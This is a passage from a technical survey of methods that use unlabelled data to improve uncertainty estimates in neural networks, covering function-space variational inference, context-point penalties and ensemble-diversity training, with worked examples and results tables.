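A function has infinitely many values, so the second term needs a definition that a computer can approximate. Sun and colleagues showed in 2018 that it equals the largest divergence over all finite sets of inputs:

KL(q(f) ‖ p(f)) = sup over X of KL(q(f_X) ‖ p(f_X))

Here f_X is the list of the function's values at the inputs in X. Searching every possible set is infeasible, so in practice X is a sample of context points, which may be unlabelled inputs. An exact calculation would cover all possible inputs, so unlabelled data would not change it, consistent with the result that unlabelled data leave a conventional posterior unchanged. Unlabelled data matter here only because the approximation uses predictions at a few inputs, and those inputs have to be chosen.

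Even for a few context points, the divergence is hard to compute for a large network because there is no formula for the distribution of its outputs. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, approximate it as follows:

1. Give every weight an independent Gaussian distribution, with mean weights m and variances S.
2. Replace the network with a linear approximation around m. With J(X) as the rates at which the outputs change with each weight, the outputs at X are then Gaussian, with mean f(X; m) and covariance J(X) S J(X)ᵀ.
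3. To avoid computing J for millions of weights, do this only for the last layer. Represent the earlier layers by a single random draw of their weights.
4. Do the same for the prior, and use the standard formula for the divergence between two Gaussians.
5. Repeat for several sampled sets of context points and keep the largest value.

The linear approximation is only for the penalty. The final predictions come from the full network, averaged over random draws of its weights.

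The designer's choice of prior width affects how much of the network's uncertainty counts as aleatoric and how much as epistemic. Suppose a patch gets a score of 4, which means a tumour probability of 0.98, and the standard deviation of the score is 0.1. If the prior for the score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is 9.8 nats. Most of that is due to the score's distance from 0, so training moves the score towards 0. Individual draws of the weights then give probabilities nearer to 0.5, and much of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If the prior's standard deviation is 10, the divergence is 4.2 nats, nearly all of it because the score's standard deviation is much smaller than the prior's. The score could stay at 4 while its standard deviation grew to 10. The averaged probability would then be about 0.65, but individual draws would strongly favour one class or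 the other, so more of the uncertainty would count as epistemic.

Carvalho, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference*, use Gaussian processes instead of distributions over weights for both the prior and the approximate posterior, so a single pass through the network gives the uncertainty. They aimed to label every pixel in an image or estimate each pixel's distance from the camera, which normally requires inverting a large covariance matrix. For four images with 10,000 pixels each, this would take on the order of 6 × 10¹³ operations. They reduce this to about 2 × 10⁵ by choosing a prior that treats different pixels as uncorrelated, although neighbouring pixels in real scenes usually belong to the same object. Their context points are again training images with added noise.

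### When the divergence is infinite

Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that, for many natural choices of prior, the divergence in the objective is infinite whatever the network has learned. It therefore cannot be used to tell good approximations from bad ones.

A model with one weight, f(x) = wx, shows why the divergence can be infinite. Whatever the distribution of w, the value at x = 2 is always exactly twice the value at x = 1. A typical Gaussian process prior also links the two values, but loosely, so the probability that one is exactly twice the other is zero. The approximation therefore puts all its probability on an event that has zero probability under the prior, which makes the divergence infinite by definition. The same happens with any finite number of weights, because one can always choose more inputs than weights.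 Burt and colleagues prove this for a broad class of networks compared with Gaussian process priors. They also prove it for two networks with one hidden layer of different widths and a common activation function.

Sampling a few context points conceals the problem. At x = 1 alone, the divergence in the example is finite and looks reasonable.

Sampling causes errors even when the true divergence is finite. Burt and colleagues showed this with Bayesian linear regression, where they could calculate the exact posterior. Every version that used sampled context points overfitted the labels to some degree, because the sampled divergence is smaller than the true one and so gives the prior too little influence. Drawing new context points at every training step came closest to the exact posterior, and keeping a single fixed set was worse. A hospital with a small collection of unlabelled slides is closer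 to having a fixed set.

Rudner, Chen and colleagues reply by using a prior that comes from the same network design as the approximation. Burt and colleagues had already shown that, in this case, the divergence between functions is no larger than the divergence between weights, which is finite for ordinary Gaussian distributions. But the designer can no longer choose a Gaussian process with well-understood behaviour as a prior. Using this prior also doesn't fix the underestimate from sampling, and Rudner, Chen and colleagues describe their estimate of the supremum as crude.

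The other replies keep the Gaussian process prior and change the measure of difference. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions with means a and b and standard deviations s and t, the squared distance is (a − b)² + (s − t)². As s shrinks to zero, the squared distance remains finite, whereas the divergence of the first distribution from the second grows without limit. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) proposes a modified divergence for the same purpose. The drawback of both proposals is that minimising a substitute, unlike minimising the original divergence, is generally not equivalent to finding the closest approximation to the true posterior.

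The objection matters less to someone who only wants useful uncertainty estimates, because a penalty at sampled context points can work well without being a valid approximation to Bayesian inference. But the Bayesian derivation then gives no reason to trust the size of the uncertainty, so the case for these methods depends on experiments.

### Results on images

Rudner, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-10 and tested whether its uncertainty could pick out pictures of house numbers. They tried two kinds of context point. One was a plain coloured rectangle, made by copying a colour value from the training images across each colour channel. The other was an unlabelled picture from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs of different objects.

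| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 93.2% | 0.043 | 0.947 |
| MC dropout | 93.6% | 0.040 | 0.924 |
| Function-space, plain rectangles | 93.4% | 0.034 | 0.948 |
| Function-space, CIFAR-100 | 93.6% | 0.026 | 0.981 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.1% | 0.019 | 0.980 |
| Ensemble of function-space networks, plain rectangles | 95.2% | 0.013 | 0.992 |

With CIFAR-100 as context, one network matched the deep ensemble at detecting house numbers, though its accuracy and calibration were worse. With plain rectangles as context, its AUROC was almost the same as an ordinary network's, so nearly all of the improvement in detection came from the unlabelled photographs, which the dropout network and the ensemble did not have. This is the best evidence here that unlabelled images can replace some of the extra networks in an ensemble. The last row suggests that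 using unlabelled images and ensembling are complementary.

Real unlabelled images were less important for a small network trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, perhaps because grey pictures of clothing are easier to tell from other images. Plain rectangles alone raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.870 to 0.962, compared with 0.892 for a deep ensemble. Using KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, as context raised it to 0.998.

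Results were less favourable on a medical task, detecting diabetic eye disease in retina scans. The training scans came from the United States, and the test scans came from both the United States and India, where clinics used different equipment. In some of the tests, the 50% or 70% of scans with the highest uncertainty went to a doctor, and the score is the network's accuracy on the rest. The ensemble had three members.

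| Method | US, none referred | US, 50% referred | India, none referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Function-space | 89.8% | 96.4% | 87.6% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| Weight-space variational | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

MC dropout was best on US scans. When half the Indian scans went to a doctor, the function-space network did better than MC dropout but worse than the ensemble. The last row shows the ordinary Bayesian method, which function-space inference should improve on. It was the least accurate before any referrals, but referral helped it most, and with 70% referred it was the most accurate of the four. Its uncertainty evidently ranked the Indian scans better than the other methods' did. Rudner, Chen and colleagues do not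 describe a run using unlabelled Indian scans as context points, which would have tested more directly what a second hospital could gain.

### A penalty for one ordinary network

Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, propose a simpler method called function-space empirical Bayes. It trains a single ordinary network and penalises scores at context points for being far from zero. A classifier whose scores are all zero gives every class the same probability. For each class k, the penalty is

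(τ/2) · f_kᵀ K⁻¹ f_k, with K = h hᵀ + I

where f_k lists the class's scores at the context points, τ sets the strength, and h lists the features of those points from a fixed network, which may be pretrained or have random weights. Ordinary weight decay applies as well.

The matrix K links context points with similar features. If two points have identical features of length 1, f_kᵀ K⁻¹ f_k is 0.67 when their scores are both 1, and 2 when their scores are 1 and −1. If their features are unrelated, it is 1 in both cases. The penalty therefore discourages opposite predictions for similar images, which is a form of the smoothness assumption.

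On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as context, the method reached an AUROC of 0.994 for detecting house numbers, compared with 0.930 for an ordinary network. Starting from a pretrained network, it reduced the ECE from 3.2% to 1.3% and left accuracy unchanged at 96.2%. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues did not compare it with deep ensembles or MC dropout. They also reported an AUROC of 0.999 for detecting unfamiliar images with a network trained on FashionMNIST, using KMNIST as context. The unfamiliar images are ordinary handwritten digits according to their table, but KMNIST according to their text. If the text is right, the network had already been trained to be uncertain about that dataset, so the result is little evidence that it can detect unfamiliar images.

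A single network has no members or weight samples whose predictions could differ, so its mutual information is always zero. The method makes the network less confident on unfamiliar images but cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Choosing context points

Lin, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification*, apply a similar penalty to deep ensembles and MC dropout. At each context point, they fit a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities, to the predictions of the ensemble or dropout network. They then penalise that distribution's divergence from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, under which every list is equally likely.

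The uniform prior fixes how the uncertainty splits between noise and lack of knowledge. With two classes, it makes every tumour probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The total uncertainty is then 0.693 nats, of which only 0.193 is mutual information, the part due to lack of knowledge. If a network matched this prior exactly at a context point, most of its uncertainty would be classed as noise, even if it had no information about the label.

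Lin and colleagues tested how the choice of context points affects the results. They trained networks on upright handwritten digits and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. Using only the upright training digits as context improved the log-likelihood for rotated digits. Adding digits rotated by 90 degrees improved it further, as did adding digits rotated by both 90 and 180 degrees. Classification errors stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from better confidence estimates.

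They also tested networks on distorted photographs, using only training images as context points. The penalty clearly improved the log-likelihood on distorted CIFAR-10 images but slightly reduced performance on undistorted ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it helped only when the distortions were strong. They attribute this to the uniform prior, which has a stronger effect when there are more classes.

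Context points from the place where the model will be used can make a network too uncertain. Suppose a strong penalty lowered the confidence of Sagawa and colleagues' standard network to 0.5 on every patch from the new hospital, without changing its 82% accuracy there. Its ECE would be 0.32, compared with 0.17 for an equally accurate network that gave every patch 0.99 confidence. The uncertain network would have the better NLL, at 0.69 against 0.84, but the pathologist could not use either network's confidence to choose which patches to check.

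A useful penalty therefore has to leave the network confident on target patches that resemble labelled ones. This depends on how heavily the penalty is weighted relative to the fit to the labels. Rudner, Chen and colleagues tuned their settings, including the kind of context point, on held-out images from the training distribution, because users normally have no other labelled images. These images cannot be used to determine how uncertain the network should be on the target data.

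### Inputs unlike the context points

Nobody can collect context points for every kind of unfamiliar input, so it matters how far the added uncertainty spreads. Using CIFAR-100 photographs as context helped the network detect close-ups of house numbers, although CIFAR-100 contains none, so the uncertainty must have spread to images that differ from the context points. However, house numbers are an easy test, since even an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.947.

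The formula for the last layer suggests when the uncertainty will spread. If the earlier layers are fixed and the last layer's weights have independent variances s_j, the score at a new input x has variance equal to the sum of s_j φ_j(x)², where φ_j(x) are the input's features. Suppose there are three features. Labelled patches have only the first, and training lowers the variance of its weight to 0.01. Context points have only the second, and the penalty raises the variance of its weight to 1.

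| Features of the new patch | Variance of its score |
|---|---|
| Only the second, like the context points | 1 |
| Only the first, like the labelled patches | 0.01 |
| 0.9 of the first and 0.1 of the second | 0.018 |
| Only the third | Whatever s₃ was at the start of training |

The new patch can look quite different from every context point and still get a high variance if the network gives it features similar to theirs. If the network gives it the features of familiar tissue, the variance is low, as with any method that suffers from feature collapse.

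The last row shows a weakness specific to sampling. If no labelled patch or context point has the third feature, neither part of the loss depends on s₃, so training does not change it. An ordinary penalty on the weights would return it to its prior value. Real features overlap and the earlier layers also change during training, so the effect will rarely be this clear. But the example shows that a penalty at context points guarantees nothing about predictions at inputs unlike both the labelled data and the context.

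### Recent alternatives to a fixed level of uncertainty

The methods above either choose in advance how uncertain the network should be at unlabelled inputs or derive it from sample sizes. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) also uses unlabelled inputs, but doesn't set their uncertainty beforehand. It trains one model to estimate how much the members of a deep ensemble would disagree, without training the ensemble.

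The model g(x, c) learns to predict how similar each training input is to a context input c, using a similarity measure that comes from the network's design. Then g(x, x) estimates how much the training data would reduce an ensemble's variance at x. The ensemble's variance at x is its variance before training minus this reduction. If nothing in the training data resembles x, the reduction is small and the variance remains high.

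The model's training targets are similarities, which can be calculated for any pair of inputs, labelled or not, so unlabelled target inputs can serve as c and make the estimate more accurate where it will be used. These inputs don't push the variance up or down. The variance is low for target patches that closely resemble labelled patches and high for those that don't, a distinction transductive dropout would struggle to make between hospitals. The calculation is still approximate, partly because feeding c into the model changes how it trains. Like the disagreement it estimates, it cannot reveal errors that all the ensemble members would share.

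*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) puts the prior on the unknown distribution of examples, instead of on the network's weights or outputs, and derives the uncertainty about the weights from it. The prior is a Dirichlet process, which combines the observed examples with a distribution F₀ that the designer supplies. In any Dirichlet process of strength α, the share of F₀ after n examples is α/(α + n). With α = 10, that is half after ten examples and 1% after 990. F₀ still determines the predictions' variance where there are no examples.

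The designer's assumption therefore loses influence overall as labelled data accumulate, which does not happen with a fixed penalty at context points. The method was developed for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Unlabelled inputs could help specify which inputs F₀ covers, but F₀ also needs labels, so the designer would still have to assume how varied those labels might be.

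## Training ensembles to disagree on unlabelled data

Training can also penalise the members of an ensemble for agreeing on unlabelled inputs, rather than setting how uncertain their averaged prediction should be there. Each member still has to fit the labelled data, so the penalty should separate the members mainly where the labels allow different answers. The aim is to make the members less likely to share errors, because their disagreement cannot reveal errors they have in common.

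The idea is older than deep ensembles. Zhang and Zhou (2009), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data to Enhance Ensemble Diversity*, imagine two pairs of classifiers that are all perfect on the labelled data. If the first pair also agree on the unlabelled data and the second pair don't, the second pair should make the better ensemble, because averaging helps only when members differ. Their method rescales each member's prediction to f = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the first of two classes, and adds to the training loss the average of

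f_i(x) · f_j(x)

over all pairs of members and all unlabelled inputs. The product is 1 when two members are certain and agree, and −1 when they are certain and disagree.

This works best for small ensembles. In an ensemble of two, the average product is −1 if the members are certain of opposite classes and 0 if both predict 0.5. With 100 members, it is only −0.01 if half are certain of each class, and still 0 if they all predict 0.5. In a large ensemble, the penalty is therefore nearly the same for disagreement, which counts as epistemic uncertainty, and shared doubt, which counts as aleatoric.

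Zhang and Zhou measured accuracy, not calibration, using ensembles of logistic regressions on 25 datasets. With 20 members, the penalty on unlabelled inputs beat no penalty on 16 datasets and did worse on three. Most changes were below one percentage point. The largest gain was 12.7 points, on a breast cancer dataset, but applying the penalty to the labelled inputs alone came within 3.3 points of that. Some of the benefit of later methods may likewise come from encouraging diversity at all, rather than from using unlabelled inputs to do it.

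### Maximising overall diversity in regression

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, apply the idea to deep ensembles that predict numbers. Their method, Maximize Overall Diversity (MOD), minimises

average NLL on labelled inputs − γ · average variance of the members' means at extra inputs

MOD uses synthetic unlabelled inputs, which it draws uniformly from the whole range of possible inputs because nobody knows which unfamiliar ones will turn up. Jain and colleagues prove that, among all distributions, the uniform one has the smallest worst-case Kullback–Leibler divergence from whatever distribution the future inputs follow. Uniform sampling is sensible for short DNA sequences, of which they had about 32,000, but for photographs it produces images of random pixels, which look nothing like slides from another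 hospital.

The reward keeps increasing as the members disagree more. If a network's output must lie between 0 and 1, the variance is highest when half the members predict 0 and half predict 1, and a large γ pushes them towards that split wherever there are no labels. Jain and colleagues recommend the largest γ that does not worsen predictions on held-out data from the training distribution. This protects predictions on familiar inputs, but it does not determine how much variance is right elsewhere.

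The first experiment fitted a curve with one input, using labels from two separate bands of inputs. An ordinary ensemble was overconfident to the left of the data, even with 120 members. Four members trained with MOD and γ = 3 were suitably uncertain there, but γ = 10 made them too uncertain everywhere.

The larger tests also used four networks. One task was to predict how strongly a protein binds to a DNA sequence, with 300 training examples for each of 38 proteins. Another was to predict people's ages from photographs, with 2,000 training images. The table gives the NLL (lower is better) on the unfamiliar test inputs. The middle columns show results for MOD's variance reward and an older penalty on correlation between the members' predictions, both computed on labelled inputs only.

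| Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary ensemble | Variance reward, labelled inputs | Correlation penalty, labelled inputs | MOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA with the strongest 10% of binding | 0.749 | 0.733 | 0.736 | 0.715 |
| DNA that is over 80% G and C | −0.694 | −0.695 | −0.681 | −0.701 |
| The oldest 10% of people | 1.310 | 1.263 | 1.173 | 1.129 |

MOD had the lowest NLL in every row. On photographs, though, the correlation penalty achieved about three-quarters of MOD's improvement without any extra inputs, and the gap between the two was much smaller than the variation between runs. MOD also slightly improved the NLL on familiar inputs in all three tests.

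Two of the three test sets favour wide predictions because Jain and colleagues chose them by label. People selected for being old are, on average, older than they look in photographs, so even a perfect model would underestimate their ages, and a model with extra variance would be penalised less for these errors. The DNA test set avoids this problem because it was selected by input, using G and C content. On that test, MOD improved the NLL by only 0.007, and adversarial training, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had proposed as an option, did equally well.

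The same doubt applies to the tests on nine standard regression datasets, where the unfamiliar examples were those with labels in the top 5%. MOD beat the ordinary ensemble on six of the nine.

### Agree to Disagree

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) uses real unlabelled inputs, taken from outside the training distribution, and applies to classifiers. In its version for two classes, the first network trains normally. The second trains on the same labels, with an added penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled inputs. If the first network predicts class ŷ for an unlabelled input and the two networks give that class probabilities p and q, the penalty is

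−ln[ p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) ]

With two classes, the expression in square brackets is the probability that labels drawn independently from the two networks differ. It equals (1 − f_i f_j)/2 in Zhang and Zhou's notation, so both penalties depend on the same product. The logarithm makes the penalty for confident agreement much larger.

| Tumour probabilities from the two networks | Penalty |
|---|---|
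| 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last three rows all have an averaged prediction of 0.5, but the penalty is lowest for confident disagreement. The penalty for doubt rises with the number of classes. Two networks that spread their probability evenly over ten classes get a penalty of 1.71, the same as two that both give 0.9 to the same class. Penalties that pull each network's scores towards zero have the opposite effect.

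This training is meant to make the networks learn different features that each explain the labelled data. For example, one network might recognise tumours by their colour and the other by the shape of their cells. If a new stain changes the colours, the two will disagree, and one of them may still be right. *Agree to Disagree* tests this approach on datasets including Camelyon17.

Complete disagreement would be a mistake, however. If there are only two classes and two networks disagree on every patch, exactly one of them is right each time. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network was right on 82% of patches from the new hospital, so a second network that always contradicted it would be right on 18%. If the two were equally confident, averaging them would give 0.5 for every patch. Disagreement is useful on the patches the first network gets wrong, but those can't be identified without labels.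 Gillis and Trappenberg similarly object that pairwise disagreement, as a measure of diversity, counts every disagreement equally, whether or not it improves the ensemble.

### Disagreeing on new classes only

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, try to confine disagreement to unfamiliar inputs. In their example, a hospital classifies X-rays automatically and checks each week's unlabelled images for a new disease. The week's images are a mixture of known conditions and possibly a new one, and nobody has separated them. The method has four steps:

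1. Train a classifier on the labelled images, and make K copies of it.
2. Assign each copy a different known class, and label the entire unlabelled set with that class.
3. Train each copy further on the labelled images and its falsely labelled set together. Stop when its accuracy on held-out labelled images is highest.
4. For a new image, average the distance between the members' predictions over all pairs. A large average suggests a new class.

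The distance between two predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they assign probability 1 to different classes.

Training must stop early, because networks usually learn the majority pattern first and memorise exceptions later. Suppose a group of similar images contains 900 labelled as pneumonia and 100 unlabelled ones that also show pneumonia. A member that gives every unlabelled image the label "healthy" trains on the correct label for 90% of the group and a wrong one for the rest, so early in training it still predicts pneumonia for the whole group. Images of a new disease all carry the label "healthy", and the member learns this quickly. A second member, assigned "pneumonia", learns that label for the same images just as quickly. The two members then agree on pneumonia and disagree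 on the new disease.

If training continues, the members also memorise the wrong labels on familiar images and begin to disagree about those too, which causes false alarms. In a test with digits 0 to 4 as the known classes, held-out accuracy began to fall after seven passes through the data. By then the members had already learned the assigned labels on the new digits. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network under a form of the cluster assumption, in which the data form clusters of similar size, each with one class and a limited share of wrong labels.

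The experiments used three networks and standard image collections with half the classes removed from the labelled data. Half of the unlabelled images came from the removed classes. The table compares the three networks with an ordinary ensemble of five and with a single classifier trained to tell labelled images from unlabelled ones. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the new ones.

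| Collection | AUROC, ordinary ensemble | AUROC, labelled-or-unlabelled classifier | AUROC, regularised disagreement | False alarms, ordinary ensemble | False alarms, regularised disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 31% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 61% | 43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 65% | 59% |

The classifier in the middle used the same unlabelled images, so training the ensemble to disagree made better use of them. On a benchmark of medical images with unseen diseases, the average AUROC rose from 0.85 for the best earlier method to 0.91. These are among the clearest gains from unlabelled data in an ensemble. But the false alarm rates remain high, and the unlabelled set must contain examples of the new class. The method therefore suits weekly checks for an outbreak better than detecting a single odd image.

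The second hospital's slides instead show known classes with an unfamiliar stain. If the stain puts its patches in a separate cluster, the members will learn their assigned labels there and disagree on nearly every patch. As with transductive dropout, the pathologist would not learn which ones to check. If the patches instead blend in with the labelled ones, wrong labels could outnumber correct ones. Camelyon17 has about twice as many unlabelled target patches as labelled training patches, so in an evenly mixed tumour cluster, about two-thirds of the labels would be wrong for the member assigned "normal". Early stopping could not protect against a wrong majority, so the hospital would have to use far fewer unlabelled patches.

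*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) adapts this kind of disagreement to ordinary semi-supervised learning. It trains several output layers, or heads, to develop different biases on the unlabelled data. It treats inputs on which the heads disagree as likely outliers and gives them less weight in training.

### Nu-ensembles: random labels that differ between members

Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *Something for (Almost) Nothing*, use unlabelled images from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so they deliberately create disagreement on familiar inputs. For each unlabelled image, their method shuffles the list of classes and gives each of the K members a different one as its label. It then trains each member separately to minimise

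NLL on labelled images + β · NLL on randomly labelled images + weight decay

Setting β to zero gives an ordinary ensemble. The random labels follow no pattern, so a member can fit them only by memorising individual images, which large networks can do.

The justification is an upper bound on the ensemble's expected NLL on new images. Leaving out the exact form of the complexity term, it is

expected NLL ≤ average NLL of the members on labelled images − a·V + complexity

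where a is a constant between 0 and 1, and the complexity term grows with the size of the weights. V is half the variance, across members, of the probability each gives to the true label, averaged over the unlabelled images. More disagreement about the true label therefore lowers the bound, provided the members still fit the labelled images and their weights stay small.

Computing V seems to require the true labels, but the random labelling makes this unnecessary. Suppose there are c classes, K is at most c, and every member fits its random labels perfectly. For any one image, there are two cases:

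- With probability K/c, one of the K members has received the true label. That member gives it probability 1 and the others give it 0. The mean is 1/K, and the variance is (1/K)(1 − 1/K) = (K − 1)/K².
- Otherwise no member has received it. All of them give it probability 0, and the variance is zero.

The expected variance is (K/c) · (K − 1)/K² = (K − 1)/(cK), and half of that is

V = (K − 1)/(2cK)

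With four members and four classes, V is 3/32, or about 0.094. A classifier for tumour and normal tissue has only two classes, so this scheme could give at most two members different labels.

The main experiment used ten ensemble members, 1,000 labelled training images, and 5,000 other images from the same collection with their labels removed.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, nu | ECE, ordinary | ECE, nu | NLL, ordinary | NLL, nu |
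|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 52.9% | 52.6% | 0.096 | 0.010 | 1.71 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 52.2% | 51.4% | 0.184 | 0.131 | 2.20 | 1.65 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 39.8% | 40.1% | 0.238 | 0.098 | 2.20 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 13.6% | 13.4% | 0.197 | 0.135 | 7.70 | 4.89 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 15.1% | 14.7% | 0.301 | 0.155 | 9.43 | 4.85 |
| CIFAR-100, two hidden layers | 10.2% | 10.3% | 0.253 | 0.040 | 5.93 | 4.17 |

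Calibration improved in every row of the table, while accuracy stayed about the same. It also improved on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of distortion at every severity, although the unlabelled images were undistorted. On CIFAR-100, however, the ordinary ensembles were so overconfident that even after large improvements, two of the three networks had NLLs of 4.89 and 4.85, worse than the 4.61 they would score by giving every class a probability of 1%.

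The theory probably explains little of the improvement. With ten members and ten classes, V is 0.045, so the diversity term lowers the bound by less than 0.045 nats, but the measured NLL on CIFAR-10 fell by between 0.27 and 0.55 nats. On CIFAR-100, V is only 0.0045. A simpler explanation is that the random labels reduce the ensemble's confidence. When ten members fit ten different labels to the same CIFAR-10 image, their average gives every class a probability of 0.1. New images that resemble the memorised ones should also get less confident predictions, which helps an ensemble that was overconfident because it had few labels.

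Pitas and Arbel also report mutual information, but between the predicted classes of two members, calculated over all the test images. The value is high when the two members' predictions are closely related. A lower value therefore means more diversity, whereas the mutual information between label and weights used elsewhere rises with diversity. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the value fell from 0.99 to 0.69.

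Their comparison included two other ways to encourage diversity. *Agree to Disagree* lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by between 4 and 9 percentage points, and it reduced the ECE of an ordinary ensemble in only three of the six settings. The test suited the method poorly because the unlabelled images were familiar ones, on which the members should agree. Masegosa's method uses no unlabelled data and instead pushes members towards different probabilities for the true label on the labelled images. It had a lower ECE than nu-ensembles in three of four settings (0.103 against 0.131 for LeNet on CIFAR-10, for example), but lower accuracy in all four. Training also took about twice as long as for an ordinary ensemble.

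The experiment also used 5,000 labelled validation images, five times as many as in the training set, to choose settings such as β. A hospital with 6,000 labelled patches would normally train on most of them. Pitas and Arbel tried training sets of up to 40,000 images, and the benefit shrank as the training set grew. With 10,000 labels, the method still helped the ResNet on CIFAR-100 but no longer on CIFAR-10. With large training sets, forcing the members to fit random labels worsened calibration.

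### Why disagreement can cause underconfidence

Too much disagreement damages calibration. Suppose ten members classify familiar images into ten classes. Each assigns probability 1 to its answer but is wrong on 30% of images, and its mistakes are random and independent of the others'. The correct class receives an average probability of about 0.7. Because the mistakes are spread over nine classes, the correct class still has the highest average on more than 99% of images, so the ensemble is right on those images. Its ECE is about 0.3, entirely from underconfidence.

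The same amount of disagreement would be appropriate if the ensemble were right only 70% of the time. Whether to add disagreement therefore depends on how overconfident the ensemble already is. The ordinary ensembles trained on 1,000 images were overconfident enough that more disagreement could help. Those trained on many more labels were less overconfident, which is probably why random labels did harm.

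The second hospital has no labels to check this on target inputs, but a later section discusses whether disagreement can be used to estimate the error there.

### Disagreement without separate unlabelled data

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, point out that a large, varied collection such as ImageNet leaves no obvious source of separate unlabelled images for the members to disagree on. Their method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), applies the penalty from *Agree to Disagree* to the hardest labelled training images instead. The weight on image n is

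weight_n = loss_n / (average loss in the batch)²

where the loss is that of the averaged ensemble. An image twice as hard as average has a weight of 1 when the average loss is 2, and a weight of 4 when the average has fallen to 0.5. The penalty therefore starts weak, while the members are still learning, and later concentrates on images they find difficult.

Comparing every pair of members takes a lot of compute in a large ensemble, because five members form 10 pairs and 50 form 1,225. SED compares one random pair in each batch. It also trains only the last two layers of a pretrained transformer, so the members share all the earlier ones.

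Rubinstein and colleagues detect unfamiliar images by taking the highest probability any member gives to each class and averaging these values over the classes. Before dividing by the number of classes, the sum is 1 if all the members are certain of the same class, and 5 if five members are certain of five different ones. The next table gives the AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from ordinary ImageNet ones. The ensembles have five members, and those in the third row also use different training settings. The fourth row applies the pairwise penalty to real unlabelled images, a collection of drawings and other renderings of ImageNet objects.

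| Method and score | Mildly distorted | Strongly distorted | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, confidence | 0.615 | 0.833 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Ordinary ensemble, confidence | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Varied training settings, confidence | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Pairwise penalty on unlabelled images, diversity score | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
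| SED, diversity score | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

SED did best on all four sets without using any unlabelled images, although its lead over the pairwise penalty applied to real unlabelled images is tiny for OpenImages. But the SED ensemble that best detected iNaturalist and OpenImages pictures classified only 82.9% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 85.4% for one network, and the one that best detected distorted images classified only 1.0% correctly. The five members of that second ensemble gave five different answers to practically every image, familiar or not, and only small differences in the diversity score separated the two groups. A clinic could not use such an ensemble as its classifier, but could run one alongside an ordinary network.

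With milder settings, SED also helped with classification. On the drawings and other renderings, an SED ensemble of five networks classified 48.7% of images correctly, compared with 44.7% for one network and 46.5% for the ensemble with varied training settings. The ensemble trained to disagree on these same images, without their labels, reached 45.2%. In this test, at least, a better way of choosing where to disagree helped more than having unlabelled images from the target.

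Other work encourages diversity using labelled data alone. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes a method called deep anti-regularized ensembles, which makes each member's weights as large as possible while still fitting the labelled data. The members then perform well on familiar inputs but very poorly on unfamiliar ones.

The strength of the disagreement penalty may matter less than one would expect from these methods, at least when ensemble members share most of their weights. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) varied the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 and the number of heads on one shared network from two to seven, using aerial and satellite images. With 95% of unfamiliar images caught, the false alarm rate stayed between 36.9% and 40.5% across all 30 combinations. That range is smaller than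 the typical variation between training runs, which was four or five percentage points. Every setting included a penalty, so the test does not show whether disagreement helped at all.

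## Learning features from unlabelled data

Penalties at context points and forced disagreement both change a network's predictions at unlabelled inputs. Unlabelled inputs can also shape the features the network uses to make predictions. The smoothness assumption depends on a measure of similarity, and comparing pixels is a poor way to measure how similar two slides are. A network trained on many unlabelled slides may learn a better measure and then need fewer labels.

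### Self-supervised Bayesian neural networks

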